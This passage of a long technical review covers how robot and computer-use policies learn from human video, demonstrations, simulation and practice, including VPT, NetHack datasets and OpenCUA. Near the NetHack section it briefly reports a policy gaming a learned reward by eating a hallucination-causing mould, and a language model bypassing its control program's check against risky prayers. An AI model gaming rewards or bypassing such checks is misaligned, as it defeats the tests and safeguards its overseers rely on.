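The abstract reports more impressive results, with a 24% lower error and success rates 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher on a real robot. All three figures compare pretraining on human video with no pretraining, although the abstract introduces them as results "with the same amount of pretraining data". On the real robot, the network pretrained on video succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, against 40% and 0% without pretraining. Ma and colleagues didn't report a robot test of the network pretrained on robot data. Their only evidence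 that video beats robot data is therefore lower prediction error, and prediction error was a poor guide to driving in ChauffeurNet.

The video also contained more demonstrations than the robot data for the same number of hours. In the 100-hour version, it had about 45,000 trajectories and the robot data about 8,000, because robots move slowly and operators pause. And the researchers had selected the video for its variety. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a human demonstration is worth more than a robot one, though a buyer choosing between an hour of each might still consider it fair.

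The first 100 hours of video reduced error on new tasks slightly more than the next 4,900 hours did. The 24% reduction implies an error of about 0.0268 without pretraining, and the first 100 hours lowered it to 0.0234.

### More video doesn't always help

Other experiments found smaller or less regular gains. Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and increased the amount of human video they used from 1% to 100% of their collection. Errors in predicting the position of a real robot's wrist fell by about a fifth, but errors in wrist rotation and finger movement did not consistently improve. In a simulated kitchen, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% with one type of network and from 39.6% to 45.4% with another. Each gain amounts to 13 or 14 extra successes in 240 attempts, which could partly be luck.

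The researchers suspect that estimation errors and the differences between human and robot hands degrade the finger labels. Their labels were also fingertip positions, which Zheng and colleagues had found less reliable than joint angles. Variety again mattered more than volume. Training on *EgoDex* alone produced errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as those from training on a similar amount of video from several sources.

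In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), adding human video first improved results and then worsened them when the labels were estimated hand motions. Average success on three tasks was 55% without human video, 58% with 1,000 hours, 75% with 3,000 and 55% again with 5,000. On one task, it fell from 100% at 3,000 hours to 40% at 5,000. With 20 attempts per task, some of this variation is chance. But when the researchers used latent actions, which are codes that a network learns for the changes between video frames, success rose steadily to 85%. This suggests that errors in the hand labels can cancel out the benefit of more video.

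The main evidence about much larger amounts of human video comes from Dyna. According to Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company's average score on 14 tasks, after further training on robot data, was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The last tenfold increase added eight points, about half as much as the one before it.

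### What robots gain from a mixture

In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026), Lin, Arora and colleagues studied what human video adds when a developer already has a good deal of robot data. They trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts. The basic policy learned from 523 hours of demonstrations on the target robots. The researchers then added other data, including 1,150 hours from other robots, 50 million examples combining pictures and text, and 2,271 hours of egocentric video.

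They used the video in two ways. In one, a vision-language model described what the person was doing, and the policy's network learned to produce these descriptions. This made the robot better at new tasks, at coping with changes in appearance and at following instructions, especially about objects that its own demonstrations had never included. In the other, the network learned latent actions. This helped when there were few robot demonstrations, but less as their number grew. Neither method made a significant difference on tasks the robot demonstrations already covered.

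Ordinary picture-and-text data brought benefits similar to those of the descriptions. Much of what robots gain from human video may therefore be a better understanding of objects and instructions rather than skill with their hands. Unlike *EgoScale*, the study didn't use estimated hand positions, so it can't settle this. The benefits of different sources added up, so a developer needn't choose between human and robot data.

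### Can people replace the robot?

UMI has replaced robot demonstrations for some tasks, because its users work with the same gripper fingers and camera as the robot. The studies used more robot data when the recording setup differed more from the robot's own body.

| Study | Human recordings | Robot data also used |
|---|---|---|
| UMI, cups in new places | 1,400 demonstrations with the robot's type of gripper | none |
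| *EgoScale* | 20,854 hours, mostly ordinary video | 4 hours, then 20 to 100 demonstrations per task |
| *HumanScale* | 5,000 hours of video | 1,500 demonstrations |
| *EgoStudy* | about 1,850 hours of video | about 350 hours, then more for the simulated kitchen |

These amounts are small compared with the thousands of hours in the largest teleoperation datasets. If they are enough, human video can replace most of the robot data used for pretraining. Generalist AI is trying to depend less on any one body by recording with many different grippers and tools, and its *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* counts about 9,000 variations so far.

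Video still can't show how hard a hand is pressing. If someone holds a glass lightly and then firmly, her fingers stop at its surface both times, so their positions look almost the same on film. A robot that moves its fingers exactly to those positions touches the glass without gripping it. A teleoperator deals with this by commanding the gripper to close further than the glass allows, and a dataset like DROID stores that command along with the actual position. A person also adjusts her grip when she feels the glass slip, but a policy trained on video has data only on the adjustment, not on the sensation that caused it.

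A robot could learn some of the force control that video doesn't capture from a few demonstrations of its own, since a glass slips in much the same way in every kitchen. *EgoScale*'s success with syringes and bottle caps suggests that it can, though some of the failures after a single robot demonstration came from losing hold of the bottle. More hours of the same video wouldn't supply the missing force data, but pressure-sensing gloves might, if the people wearing them apply real force, for example by actually squeezing a toothpaste tube.

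## A simulated robot hand: 25 demonstrations, then practice

A robot can learn for itself how hard to grip a tool, but only if it manages to pick the tool up. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues measured how much a few human demonstrations help it do that.

The experiments used a simulation of ADROIT, a five-fingered robot hand that can move in 24 ways. In one task, the hand had to pick up a hammer and drive a nail all the way into a board. The nail's position changed with each attempt, and friction could hold the nail against a force of up to 15 newtons, about the weight of a litre and a half of water.

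The researchers compared three ways of training the hand until it succeeded 90% of the time.

- With a success-only reward, the hand earns something when the nail is fully in and nothing otherwise.
- A shaped reward also pays for partial progress, such as moving the hand closer to the hammer. Somebody has to design it for each task, which Rajeswaran and colleagues found laborious.
- With demonstrations, the policy first cloned 25 recordings and then practised with the success-only reward. For the hammer, a person made the recordings by wearing a virtual-reality headset and a sensor glove that moved the simulated hand.

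| Task | Success-only reward | Shaped reward | 25 demonstrations, then practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer in a nail | never | 50 hours | 6.1 hours |
| Carry a ball to a target | never | 98 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Unlatch and open a door | never | 16 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Turn a pen in the fingers | 322 hours | 96 hours | 3.3 hours |

These are hours of simulated movement. Each round of practice had 200 two-second attempts, so the 55 rounds of hammering came to 11,000 attempts and 6.1 hours. (Rajeswaran and colleagues conclude that their method needs less than five hours, but two of their four times are longer.) The 25 demonstrations saved 44 hours of practice. They contain 50 seconds of hammering in total, if each lasts as long as an attempt.

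The result for the pen is less impressive than it looks, because the 3.3 hours leave out the practice behind the demonstrations. People couldn't feel the pen through the glove and struggled to demonstrate the task, so the researchers took the 25 demonstrations from a policy that had already practised for many rounds with a shaped reward.

### Why random action gets nowhere

Reinforcement learning of this kind adjusts the network in the direction

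$$g = \sum_{\text{practice}} A(o,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

The advantage $A(o,a)$ is how much better things went after the action than the algorithm expected. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the change to the network that makes the action more likely. If all 200 attempts in a round fail, they all earn zero, so every advantage is zero and the network doesn't change.

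Suppose random finger movements pick up the hammer once in 1,000 attempts, a hand holding the hammer brings it over the nail once in 1,000, and it then strikes hard enough once in 1,000. Then one attempt in a billion succeeds, and a billion two-second attempts take 63 years. Random movement succeeded only in the pen task, probably because the pen starts in the hand and some target angles are close to its starting angle.

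Even a poor cloned policy can change this. The policies cloned from the 25 demonstrations usually failed. The hammering policy often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. If it got hold of the hammer in half of its attempts, reached the nail in a tenth of those, and drove the nail in a tenth of those, it would succeed once in 200 attempts, or once per round. Reinforcement learning can build on that one success.

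Rajeswaran and colleagues also kept the demonstrations in use during practice, because a recording of a good swing is of little use to a policy that still drops the hammer. They added a second sum to $g$, which makes the demonstrated actions more likely. In round $k$ its weight is

$$w = 0.1 \times 0.95^{k} \times \max A$$

where $\max A$ is the largest advantage in the current round of practice. By round 55, the factor $0.95^k$ has fallen to 6%. The demonstrations therefore guide the early rounds and hardly restrain a policy that has become as good as the demonstrator.

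The demonstrations also affected how the hand moved. Policies that learned from a shaped reward held the hammer in strange ways, and in the ball task they often failed when the ball's size or weight changed. Policies that started from demonstrations produced more human-looking movements and were more robust to such changes. People have sensible grasping habits that are hard to write into a reward.

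On real robot hands, demonstrations have saved less time. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation* had no hardware test, but *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested tasks such as turning a valve. People recorded 20 demonstrations by moving the robot's fingers by hand, and these roughly halved the learning time. Practice alone could already solve these tasks, so there was less time for demonstrations to save.

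### Ten demonstrations into a thousand

A simulator can also turn a few demonstrations into many. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *MimicGen* that people reach for a mug in much the same way wherever it stands on the counter, so most of a large dataset repeats a few movements in different places. Their program generates those repetitions automatically.

1. A person records about ten demonstrations of a task by teleoperating a simulated robot.
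2. The program cuts each demonstration into pieces that each concern one object, such as grasping the mug and then putting it in the drawer. Someone has to specify the sequence of objects.
3. The simulator places the objects somewhere new, and the program picks a recorded piece for each.
4. It moves the piece so that the gripper keeps the same position relative to the object. If $O$ is the object's position and orientation in the recording, $O'$ the same in the new scene, and $G_t$ the recorded position and orientation of the gripper at moment $t$, the new target is $G'_t = O'O^{-1}G_t$. If the mug has moved 20 centimetres and turned by 90 degrees, so does the reach towards it.
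5. The program joins the pieces with straight-line movements, and the simulated robot carries out the result.
6. If the robot completes the task, the program saves the episode as a new demonstration. Otherwise it discards the episode.

This procedure generated more than 50,000 demonstrations across 18 tasks from about 200 human ones. The table shows how often cloned policies succeeded in four of those tasks.

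| Task | 10 human demonstrations | 1,000 generated, same range of positions | 1,000 generated, widest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread a needle through a tripod | 19% | 98% | 38% |
| Assemble three parts | 1% | 82% | 13% |
| Screw a nut onto a bolt | 9% | 93% | 73% |
| Load a coffee machine | 74% | 100% | 77% |

Mandlekar and colleagues compared policies trained on 200 generated demonstrations with policies trained on 200 human ones. The two did about equally well in most of the tasks compared, although the generated demonstrations came from only ten recordings. Increasing the number of generated demonstrations from 1,000 to 5,000 helped little.

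The copies vary the scene much more than the way of doing the task. In one version of a gear-assembly task, more than 850 of the 1,000 saved episodes came from just three of the human demonstrations, because the others rarely worked when the program moved them. The dataset also lacks any scene in which every replay failed, because the program saves only successes.

Mandlekar and colleagues also tried the method on a real arm. It took 243 attempts to generate 200 demonstrations of stacking blocks and 192 attempts to generate 100 of loading a coffee machine. The resulting policies succeeded in 36% and 14% of trials, respectively. Policies trained on the ten original recordings never succeeded, even over a smaller range of positions. Still, policies trained on generated data had done far better in simulation. The researchers suspect the gap comes from the movements that join the pieces of the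 recordings, which they had made ten times longer to protect the hardware. The camera image doesn't show why the arm is making these movements.

### The gap between simulation and reality

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a larger attempt that trained a robot's movements without human demonstrations. Programs planned the movements by choosing from stored grasps, checking that the arm could carry them out, and trying again after a failure. They produced 1.7 million episodes, 22 times as many as DROID has, in a collection of more than 200,000 virtual rooms.

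A policy trained this way can depend on details found only in the simulator, such as a particular shine on a table or an exact amount of friction. The researchers therefore randomly varied the lighting, textures, camera positions and friction, hoping that a real room would look like one more variation. They also added noise to the programs' actions so that the recordings would include small errors and the movements that correct them.

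In 120 trials of picking up and placing objects on real tables, their policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a newer version of Physical Intelligence's π0 that had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real recordings. One of their tests suggests that the network mattered at least as much as the data, though the researchers credit the data for the gap. When they trained a network of π0's design on the same simulated episodes, it succeeded 46.5% of the time. The other 33 points of the gap must come from the choice of network and how they trained it.

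Doors were much harder. In nine trials, the robot grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice, though hardware faults interfered.

All of the tasks in *MolmoB0T* involve rigid objects or objects with hinged or sliding parts, and *MimicGen* also used only rigid objects. Cloth is harder to simulate. A mug's position and orientation can be described with six numbers, but a crumpled towel's shape takes thousands, and the simulator also has to compute the forces wherever the cloth touches itself. Demonstrations of folding laundry, which teleoperators spend many hours recording, are therefore among the hardest to replace with simulated data.

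### Two hundred bad demonstrations

If a simulator is good enough, practice can start from even poor demonstrations. In *EXPERTGEN* (2026), Xu, Gong and colleagues had a language model write programs for eight tabletop tasks. They recorded 1,000 demonstrations per task from these programs, which succeeded between 9% and 66% of the time.

A diffusion policy first learned to imitate the demonstrations. This kind of network starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short movement. Different random numbers produce different movements, all roughly like the demonstrated ones. Reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success, then found which numbers to feed in while the network stayed fixed, which kept practice close to sensible movements.

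For putting an object into a closed drawer, the program succeeded 9% of the time, the clone 0.5%, and the policy after practice 81%. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations did not get above 2% on any of the eight tasks.

On four of the tasks, Xu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations. The results after practice hardly changed with 200 or more, but with 50, average success fell from roughly 90% to 58%. The demonstrations need to be good and varied enough that the right movement is among those the clone can produce.

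Human demonstrations still helped. On stacking a banana on a can, the second-hardest of the eight tasks, practice that started from the scripted demonstrations reached 67% success. The researchers then recorded six human demonstrations and expanded them to 1,000 with a successor to MimicGen. With these, both the cloned policy and the policy after practice did substantially better.

Practice can also correct for wrong physics in the demonstrations, if the simulator has the right physics. When the researchers made the simulated drawer stiffer than in the recordings, the clone's success rate fell by 41 percentage points, while the success rate after practice fell by 0.1 points. But practice can't correct the simulator's errors. On a real drawer, the final camera-driven policy succeeded 65% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the simulated expert it learned from. The expert also received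 the exact position of everything, so relying on cameras may explain part of the drop. A policy cloned directly from the scripts opened the real drawer only 10% of the time.

### Practice as a source of demonstrations

In *DISCODEMO*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) let a simulated robot practise and then used its successful attempts as demonstrations for another policy. They began with 20 human demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or a peg in a hole, and used these mainly as starting points.

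At first, each practice run begins near the end of a human demonstration, for example with the banana already above the bowl, so even clumsy movements succeed fairly often. Once the robot succeeds reliably from there, the starting point moves a little earlier, and this repeats until runs start at the beginning of the demonstration. This avoids the one-in-a-billion problem because the robot has to find only one step at a time.

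A robot trained only to succeed tends to settle on one way of doing the task, and a policy that copies it has nothing to go on once it strays. Park and colleagues therefore added a reward for variety,

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, y\, r_{\text{variety}}$$

where $y$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Without $y$, the robot could collect the reward by failing in many different ways, and it never learned the task.

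They generated 3,000 demonstrations per task and trained π0.5 further on them, then did the same with data from other methods. On a real arm, with 20 trials per task, the policy trained on the varied demonstrations succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the best alternative. In simulation, the figures were 62% and 40%. Training on the original 20 human demonstrations gave poor results. Training on demonstrations made with MimicGen gave better results, but the policy copied the humans' detours, such as circling the banana before grasping it. Too much variety also lowered success, which was highest on average at an intermediate value of $\alpha$.

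Adding DAgger, with the simulated robot as the expert, improved results further. More varied demonstrations evidently don't cover every mistake a policy will make.

### Tasks that operators can't demonstrate

All of these methods rely on a person or program that can complete the task at least sometimes. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, chose three tasks that skilled teleoperators almost always fail: carrying a plate of eight small tomatoes, passing a marker between two grippers and standing it on end, and pouring wine into a glass. In ten attempts at each task, the operators succeeded only once overall, with the marker.

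The operators could still explain what went wrong. Song and colleagues gave a coding agent a description of each task, and it wrote a program that changes the operator's risky commands before they reach the robot. For instance, the program keeps both grippers at the same height while the robot carries the plate. After every ten attempts, the agent studied the recordings and revised its program. The success rate rose to 70% for the tomatoes and 90% for each of the other tasks.

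Policies trained on the resulting recordings, including the failures, succeeded in 60% to 70% of trials when the same program filtered their commands. Without the program, the tomato policy never succeeded and the other two succeeded 40% of the time, so the robot had not fully learned to avoid the mistakes the program prevented. With ten trials per result, the differences between tasks mean little. Unlike practice in a simulator, though, this approach needs no model of how wine pours or tomatoes roll.

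### Practice on real robots

Physical Intelligence trained a policy called $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ using RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, corrections and practice on real robots (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025).

1. The policy trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of the chosen task, such as making espresso.
2. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
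3. A second network learns from all the data so far to predict how many more steps the robot will need to succeed.
4. The change in that prediction gives each action an advantage. Suppose the network expects a shirt to take 300 more steps, and 50 steps later it expects 220. The robot has saved 30 steps, so the advantage is +30. If it drops a sleeve and the estimate rises to 320, the advantage is −70.
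5. The policy trains on everything, good and bad, by imitation. An extra input marks whether each action had a high advantage. When the robot works, the computer always sets this input to "high".
6. The process returns to step 2.

The extra input is like the operator numbers that Allshire and colleagues used, but it marks actions as good or bad, so the policy can learn from a failed attempt without learning to fail. The corrections teach the policy how to recover from mistakes, as they did in box folding. The robot's other attempts show which of its habits waste time. This is hard to learn from teleoperators, who are often slow themselves.

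On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled throughput, the number of tasks completed in a given time, and roughly halved the failure rate. Fewer failures alone may not explain the gain in throughput. For example, if failures fell from 20% to 10%, successes per attempt would rise by only an eighth, so doubling throughput would also require each attempt to take about 44% less time. The company reports that one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without a break and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

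RECAP still starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, but further improvement takes less human effort because a person has to intervene only when the robot goes wrong. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapted the method to a humanoid that works in shops.

### What practice needs

Practice requires a reliable test of success. A simulator can check the depth of a nail exactly, but Amin and colleagues needed people to judge real attempts, and people may disagree about whether a room is tidy. Bad work can also pass a simple test. In one of Park and colleagues' peg tasks, before they added a penalty for rough handling, only 24% of the runs that counted as successes passed checks for problems such as excessive force and pushing the board around.

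Failure during practice also has to be safe. The simulated hand could drop its hammer thousands of times, but one crash could wreck the Stanford helicopter. The student who implants lenses in mouse brains can't fail safely either, and a simulator would help her less than it helps the robot hand, because living tissue is soft and hard to model.

Finally, something has to reset the scene after each attempt, which the simulator did instantly. If a person took ten seconds to replace the hammer and pull out the nail, 11,000 attempts would require about 31 hours of resetting for 6 hours of practice. Park and colleagues' method is even harder to use on a physical robot because it has to restart from the middle of a task, with the peg halfway into the hole. A robot can reset some tasks itself, such as by crumpling a shirt it has just folded, but tasks like slicing tomatoes need new materials for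 every attempt.

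## Minecraft and computer use: plenty of video, no record of the actions

Practice alone fails in Minecraft, though it is easy to arrange in a computer game. Players gather materials in a world of blocks and make things from them. The first useful task, chopping wood from a tree, takes 60 consecutive attack actions at 20 actions a second. A policy that chooses at random whether to attack succeeds once in $2^{60}$ attempts, or about a billion billion.

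Demonstrations could get a policy past this point, and the internet has an enormous amount of Minecraft video. But the video has no action labels, because nobody saved the key presses and mouse movements. These inputs are easier to recover than the finger movements in head-camera video, since a keyboard has a limited number of keys and the game responds to them by fixed rules.

### Paying a few players to label everyone else's videos

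*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) recovered the missing action labels with an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action the player took at a given moment from what happened before and after it. The OpenAI project had six steps.

1. They hired players through a freelancing website for $20 an hour. A modified copy of the game stored the picture, the key presses and the mouse movements as they played. At first, the only instruction was to play as they normally would.
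2. They trained the inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. On other recordings by hired players, it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.
3. They searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. A classifier removed segments with channel logos, players' faces or the wrong game mode, which left about 70,000 hours.
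4. The inverse dynamics model labelled those 70,000 hours.
5. A policy with half a billion parameters learned by behaviour cloning from the labelled videos.
6. They trained the policy further, on narrower sets of recordings and then by reinforcement learning.

The researchers used about 4,500 hours of paid play for their results, including some only for statistics, at a cost of about $90,000. They paid players about $160,000 in total, because software bugs spoiled some recordings and they abandoned some of their ideas. They could probably have spent much less. In a test on a smaller set of videos, policies did about as well with labels from a model trained on 100 hours of play, which cost $2,000, as with labels from one trained on 1,962 hours. Paying people to record 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million at the same rate.

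### Why a past action is easier to infer than the next one

A policy has to choose its action from what has happened so far. If a recording has $T$ moments, cloning trains it to estimate

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

while the inverse dynamics model estimates

$$p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, \dots, o_T)$$

and can therefore look at later frames too.

Suppose a player stands between a cave on her left and some pigs on her right. A policy has to predict her next action from the video so far, which may not show whether she wants iron or food. An inverse dynamics model is also given the frames that follow, and if they show the view swinging to the left, she moved the mouse to the left. It has to learn only how the game responds to its controls, which is the same for every player, while the policy has to learn what people tend to want in every situation they get into. Baker's group found that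 an inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well.

If the 90.6% accuracy applies to every frame, about two frames in each second of video have a wrong key label. These errors apparently do little harm to cloning, since labels from better-trained models hardly improved the policies. A consistent error would do more harm, because the policy would learn it as if it were human behavior.

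### The results with and without practice

From the videos alone, the policy learned to chop trees, saw planks, swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. It was much less productive than a person. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, or about one every five hours, while the hired players made 5.44. (A crafting table is the workbench that players need for most tools.)

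The researchers paid players about $8,000 for 420 hours of recordings in which they built a simple house from scratch. After further cloning on these narrower recordings, the policy made 213 times as many crafting tables and made stone tools for the first time. If the starting rate was the same 0.19 tables per hour, the new rate was about 40 per hour, far more than building a house requires.

The goal for reinforcement learning was to get a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes proficient players more than 20. The agent received a reward for each item needed along the way, so someone had to work out the sequence of items beforehand.

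| Training | How far the policy got |
|---|---|
| Practice only | occasional sticks, no reliable supply of wood |
| Cloning from videos, then practice | iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| The same, with extra cloning from videos of early play | iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Human players with the same goal got an iron pickaxe in 57% of games, diamonds in 15% and a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The policy got iron pickaxes and diamonds more often than they did, but diamond pickaxes much less often. It had played about 1.3 million ten-minute games in training, or almost 25 years in total.

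During practice, a penalty kept the policy close to the cloned one. Without it, the policy never got past crafting tables. It seems to have forgotten later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while learning to gather wood. For a similar reason, Rajeswaran and colleagues had kept using demonstrations while their simulated hand practised.

Baker and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Policies made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video. Among policies also trained on the house recordings, only the one trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. But that policy was also about seven times as large as the others, so the extra video may not explain the whole difference.

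### NetHack: 1.5 million games without the key presses

NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that draws its monsters as letters, seems at first to be an exception to the shortage. A public server has stored its players' games for years, and Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues turned about 1.5 million of them into a dataset in *Dungeons and Data* (2022). The dataset fits on a $30 drive when compressed. It covers 48,454 players between 2009 and 2020 and includes about 22,000 wins, although winning can take a person years of practice.

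But the server stored only what appeared on the screen, so the human games have no action labels either. The researchers therefore added a second collection, with every key press and the score, of about 110,000 games played by AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules and won a NetHack competition in 2021.

The table gives average scores for policies trained on the two collections, with randomly assigned characters.

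| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random key presses | 0 |
| Cloned from human games, with inferred actions | 5 |
| Cloned from AutoAscend | 554 |
| Practice only | 868 |
| Practice with human games | 884 |
| Practice with AutoAscend's games | 1,282 |
| AutoAscend | 10,105 |
| Human players | 127,218 |

The human average comes mostly from a small number of very long games. The median human score was 836, so a typical game on the server ended early.

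The human games were almost useless for training the cloned policy, though they contained far better play than AutoAscend's. The inverse dynamics model is a likely reason. The Minecraft model was trained on hired players who used most of the game's controls for their intended purposes, whereas the NetHack model was trained on a policy that pressed keys at random and so saw very little of the game. It couldn't identify an expert's actions deep in the dungeon if its training data contained nothing like them. Hambro and colleagues suggest training it on more competent play.

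Missing labels aren't the only problem. The policy cloned from AutoAscend had 3.5 billion correctly labelled steps and still scored about a twentieth as much as AutoAscend. AutoAscend keeps track of the monsters it has met and works through a list of priorities, neither of which the screen shows directly. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) describes new recordings that also label the strategy AutoAscend was following at each moment. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) reports that the average score of cloned policies rises smoothly as their prediction error falls. In Minecraft, by contrast, Baker's group often found that prediction error was a poor guide to how well a policy played.

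Other researchers have since tried to do without recordings of play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 project that trained a policy to play NetHack, using a reward learned from a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The policy succeeded 40% of the time at a task that should have taken it deep into the dungeon, but it stayed on the first level. There it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made every monster seem to keep changing into another and let the policy complete the task.

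Language models can also play directly. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes two games by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which used a control program with a check against risky prayers. Praying heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. In the first game, the model bypassed the check, prayed and died with a score of 576. In the second, after more experience, it waited until the program allowed a prayer and scored 25,822. That is two and a half times AutoAscend's average, but each result is from a single game chosen as an illustration, and winning scores are far higher.

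The human games are useful for measuring progress, which doesn't require key presses. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) scores a player by the chance that a human who reached the same depth and experience would eventually win, on a scale from 0% for a new character to 100% for winning.

### Recording people at their computers

Office software has the same shortage of recorded actions as Minecraft. Many people publish videos of themselves using a spreadsheet, but hardly any include a log of their clicks. The direct solution is to record people with software that saves both the video and the actions.

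In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a recorder and used it to collect AgentNet, which contains 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. More than 600 people contributed, including students, freelancers and staff of four annotation companies. They chose from about 200 applications and websites and recorded roughly ten tasks an hour. Collection took six months and cost about $20,000, or roughly $9 per hour of work. That is about a tenth of HSBC's estimate for an hour of robot teleoperation. The lower cost is unsurprising because contributors used their own computers.

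The raw logs have to be processed before a policy can learn from them. A task can produce thousands of tiny mouse movements, which software condenses into steps such as "click here" or "type this", with an average of 18.6 steps per task. The software pairs each step with a screenshot from before the mouse started moving. In a screenshot taken at the moment of the click, the pointer would already be on the right button, and the policy could learn to click wherever the pointer was.

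Even so, plain behaviour cloning on 27,000 recordings succeeded in only 4.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. Wang and colleagues then had a language model write a plausible reason for each recorded step, including what had just happened and what should come next. They trained policies to produce this reasoning before each action. With the reasoning and some other changes to training, success rose to 18.5% on the same number of recordings, so the policies apparently needed reasons as well as the recorded actions.

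The recorder doesn't require flawless demonstrations either. The language model compares the screen before and after each step and flags mistakes. Training leaves out the mistaken action but keeps the later steps, whose written reasoning can mention the error and how to correct it. A similar method might make L2D's recordings of learner drivers usable.

The largest OpenCUA policy, whose training data included more human recordings and 8,000 runs by other AI systems, reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% at the time. Small differences could still make the OpenCUA policies fail. One of the smaller policies completed 20.1% of tasks on a single attempt and 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts, even though it used no deliberate randomness and the starting screens differed only in details such as the date.

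### Labelling tutorials

In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the Minecraft method to software tutorials on YouTube. They collected about 10,000 hours of video and cut the talking and slides using a program that looks for a mouse pointer. Using recordings made with the OpenCUA tool, they trained one network to detect when an action happened and another to work out what it was, such as where the person clicked. The two networks extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos.

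Their accuracy depended on how much an action changes the screen.

| Action | Share that the first network detected | Share of details that the second got right |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 80% | 74% |
| Click | 76% | 71% |
| Type text | 64% | 67% |
| Drag | 52% | 37% |
| Press a single key | 8% | 36% |
| All actions | 70% | 66% |

Multiplying the overall figures suggests that the networks correctly recovered a little under half of people's actions, though the two columns come from different videos. A policy trained on these labels would have few examples of people using the Escape key.

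The videos still helped. A policy trained only on human recordings with true labels succeeded in 9.3% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, whether it had 20 steps or 50. Training it on the videos beforehand raised success to 14.1% within 20 steps and 15.8% within 50. With half the video data, success within 50 steps was 13.3%, so the second half added less than the first. At 50 steps, the full gain is about 24 more successes on 369 tasks.

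Hand-recorded data produced a better policy from the same starting network, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An OpenCUA version reached about 28% within 50 steps. It trained on over 41,000 human recordings with written reasoning, but also on much other data, so the result doesn't prove that true action labels made the difference. Still, tutorials with inferred actions haven't yet replaced human recordings.

*The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, from the American company Standard Intelligence, describes FDM-1, a policy that controls the mouse and keyboard from screen video at 30 frames a second. Contractors recorded 40,000 hours to train an inverse dynamics model, which then labelled 11 million hours of screen video, a much larger collection than the Minecraft one. FDM-1 trained on an unspecified portion of that video. The inverse dynamics model labelled 275 hours for each hour the contractors recorded,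 compared with about 36 in Minecraft.

The company compared policies trained on inferred labels with policies trained on the contractors' recordings. Inferred labels gave better results for pointing, clicking and operating menus, but the policies learned typing faster from the contractors' recordings. Training on the recordings ended sooner because there was less contractor data. The company ran all of these tests in-house, and its announcement gives no score on OSWorld or any similar public test, so FDM-1 can't be ranked against the other policies.

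Standard Intelligence also claims that the largest open dataset of computer actions is less than 20 hours of video at 30 frames a second. That looks too low. Lu's group trained one of its networks on 154 hours of screen video with logged actions, and open-world-agents trained *Generalist-IDM-1B*, an inverse dynamics model, on 267 hours of play from 29 PC games. The company may be counting only certain kinds of recording.

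Policies for computer use can also be trained through practice. Standard Intelligence runs 80,000 virtual computers that it can copy in the middle of a task, so nobody has to reset a scene by hand. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 30,000 tasks whose results a program can check, and reports that both demonstrations and reinforcement learning improved openly available models. Practice is harder to arrange for work that no program can grade, such as writing a tactful reply to a complaint, or that affects anything outside the virtual computer, such as sending that reply.

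Most contributors to these datasets performed tasks in order to record them, not as part of their jobs. Only 12.9% of AgentNet's tasks needed professional knowledge, by a language model's estimate. An employer who recorded its accountants at work would probably capture more professional knowledge, but also passwords, customers' details and private messages. AgentNet's reviewers rejected any recording that contained private information, and they might have to reject most recordings from an accounts department.

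### What the screen doesn't show

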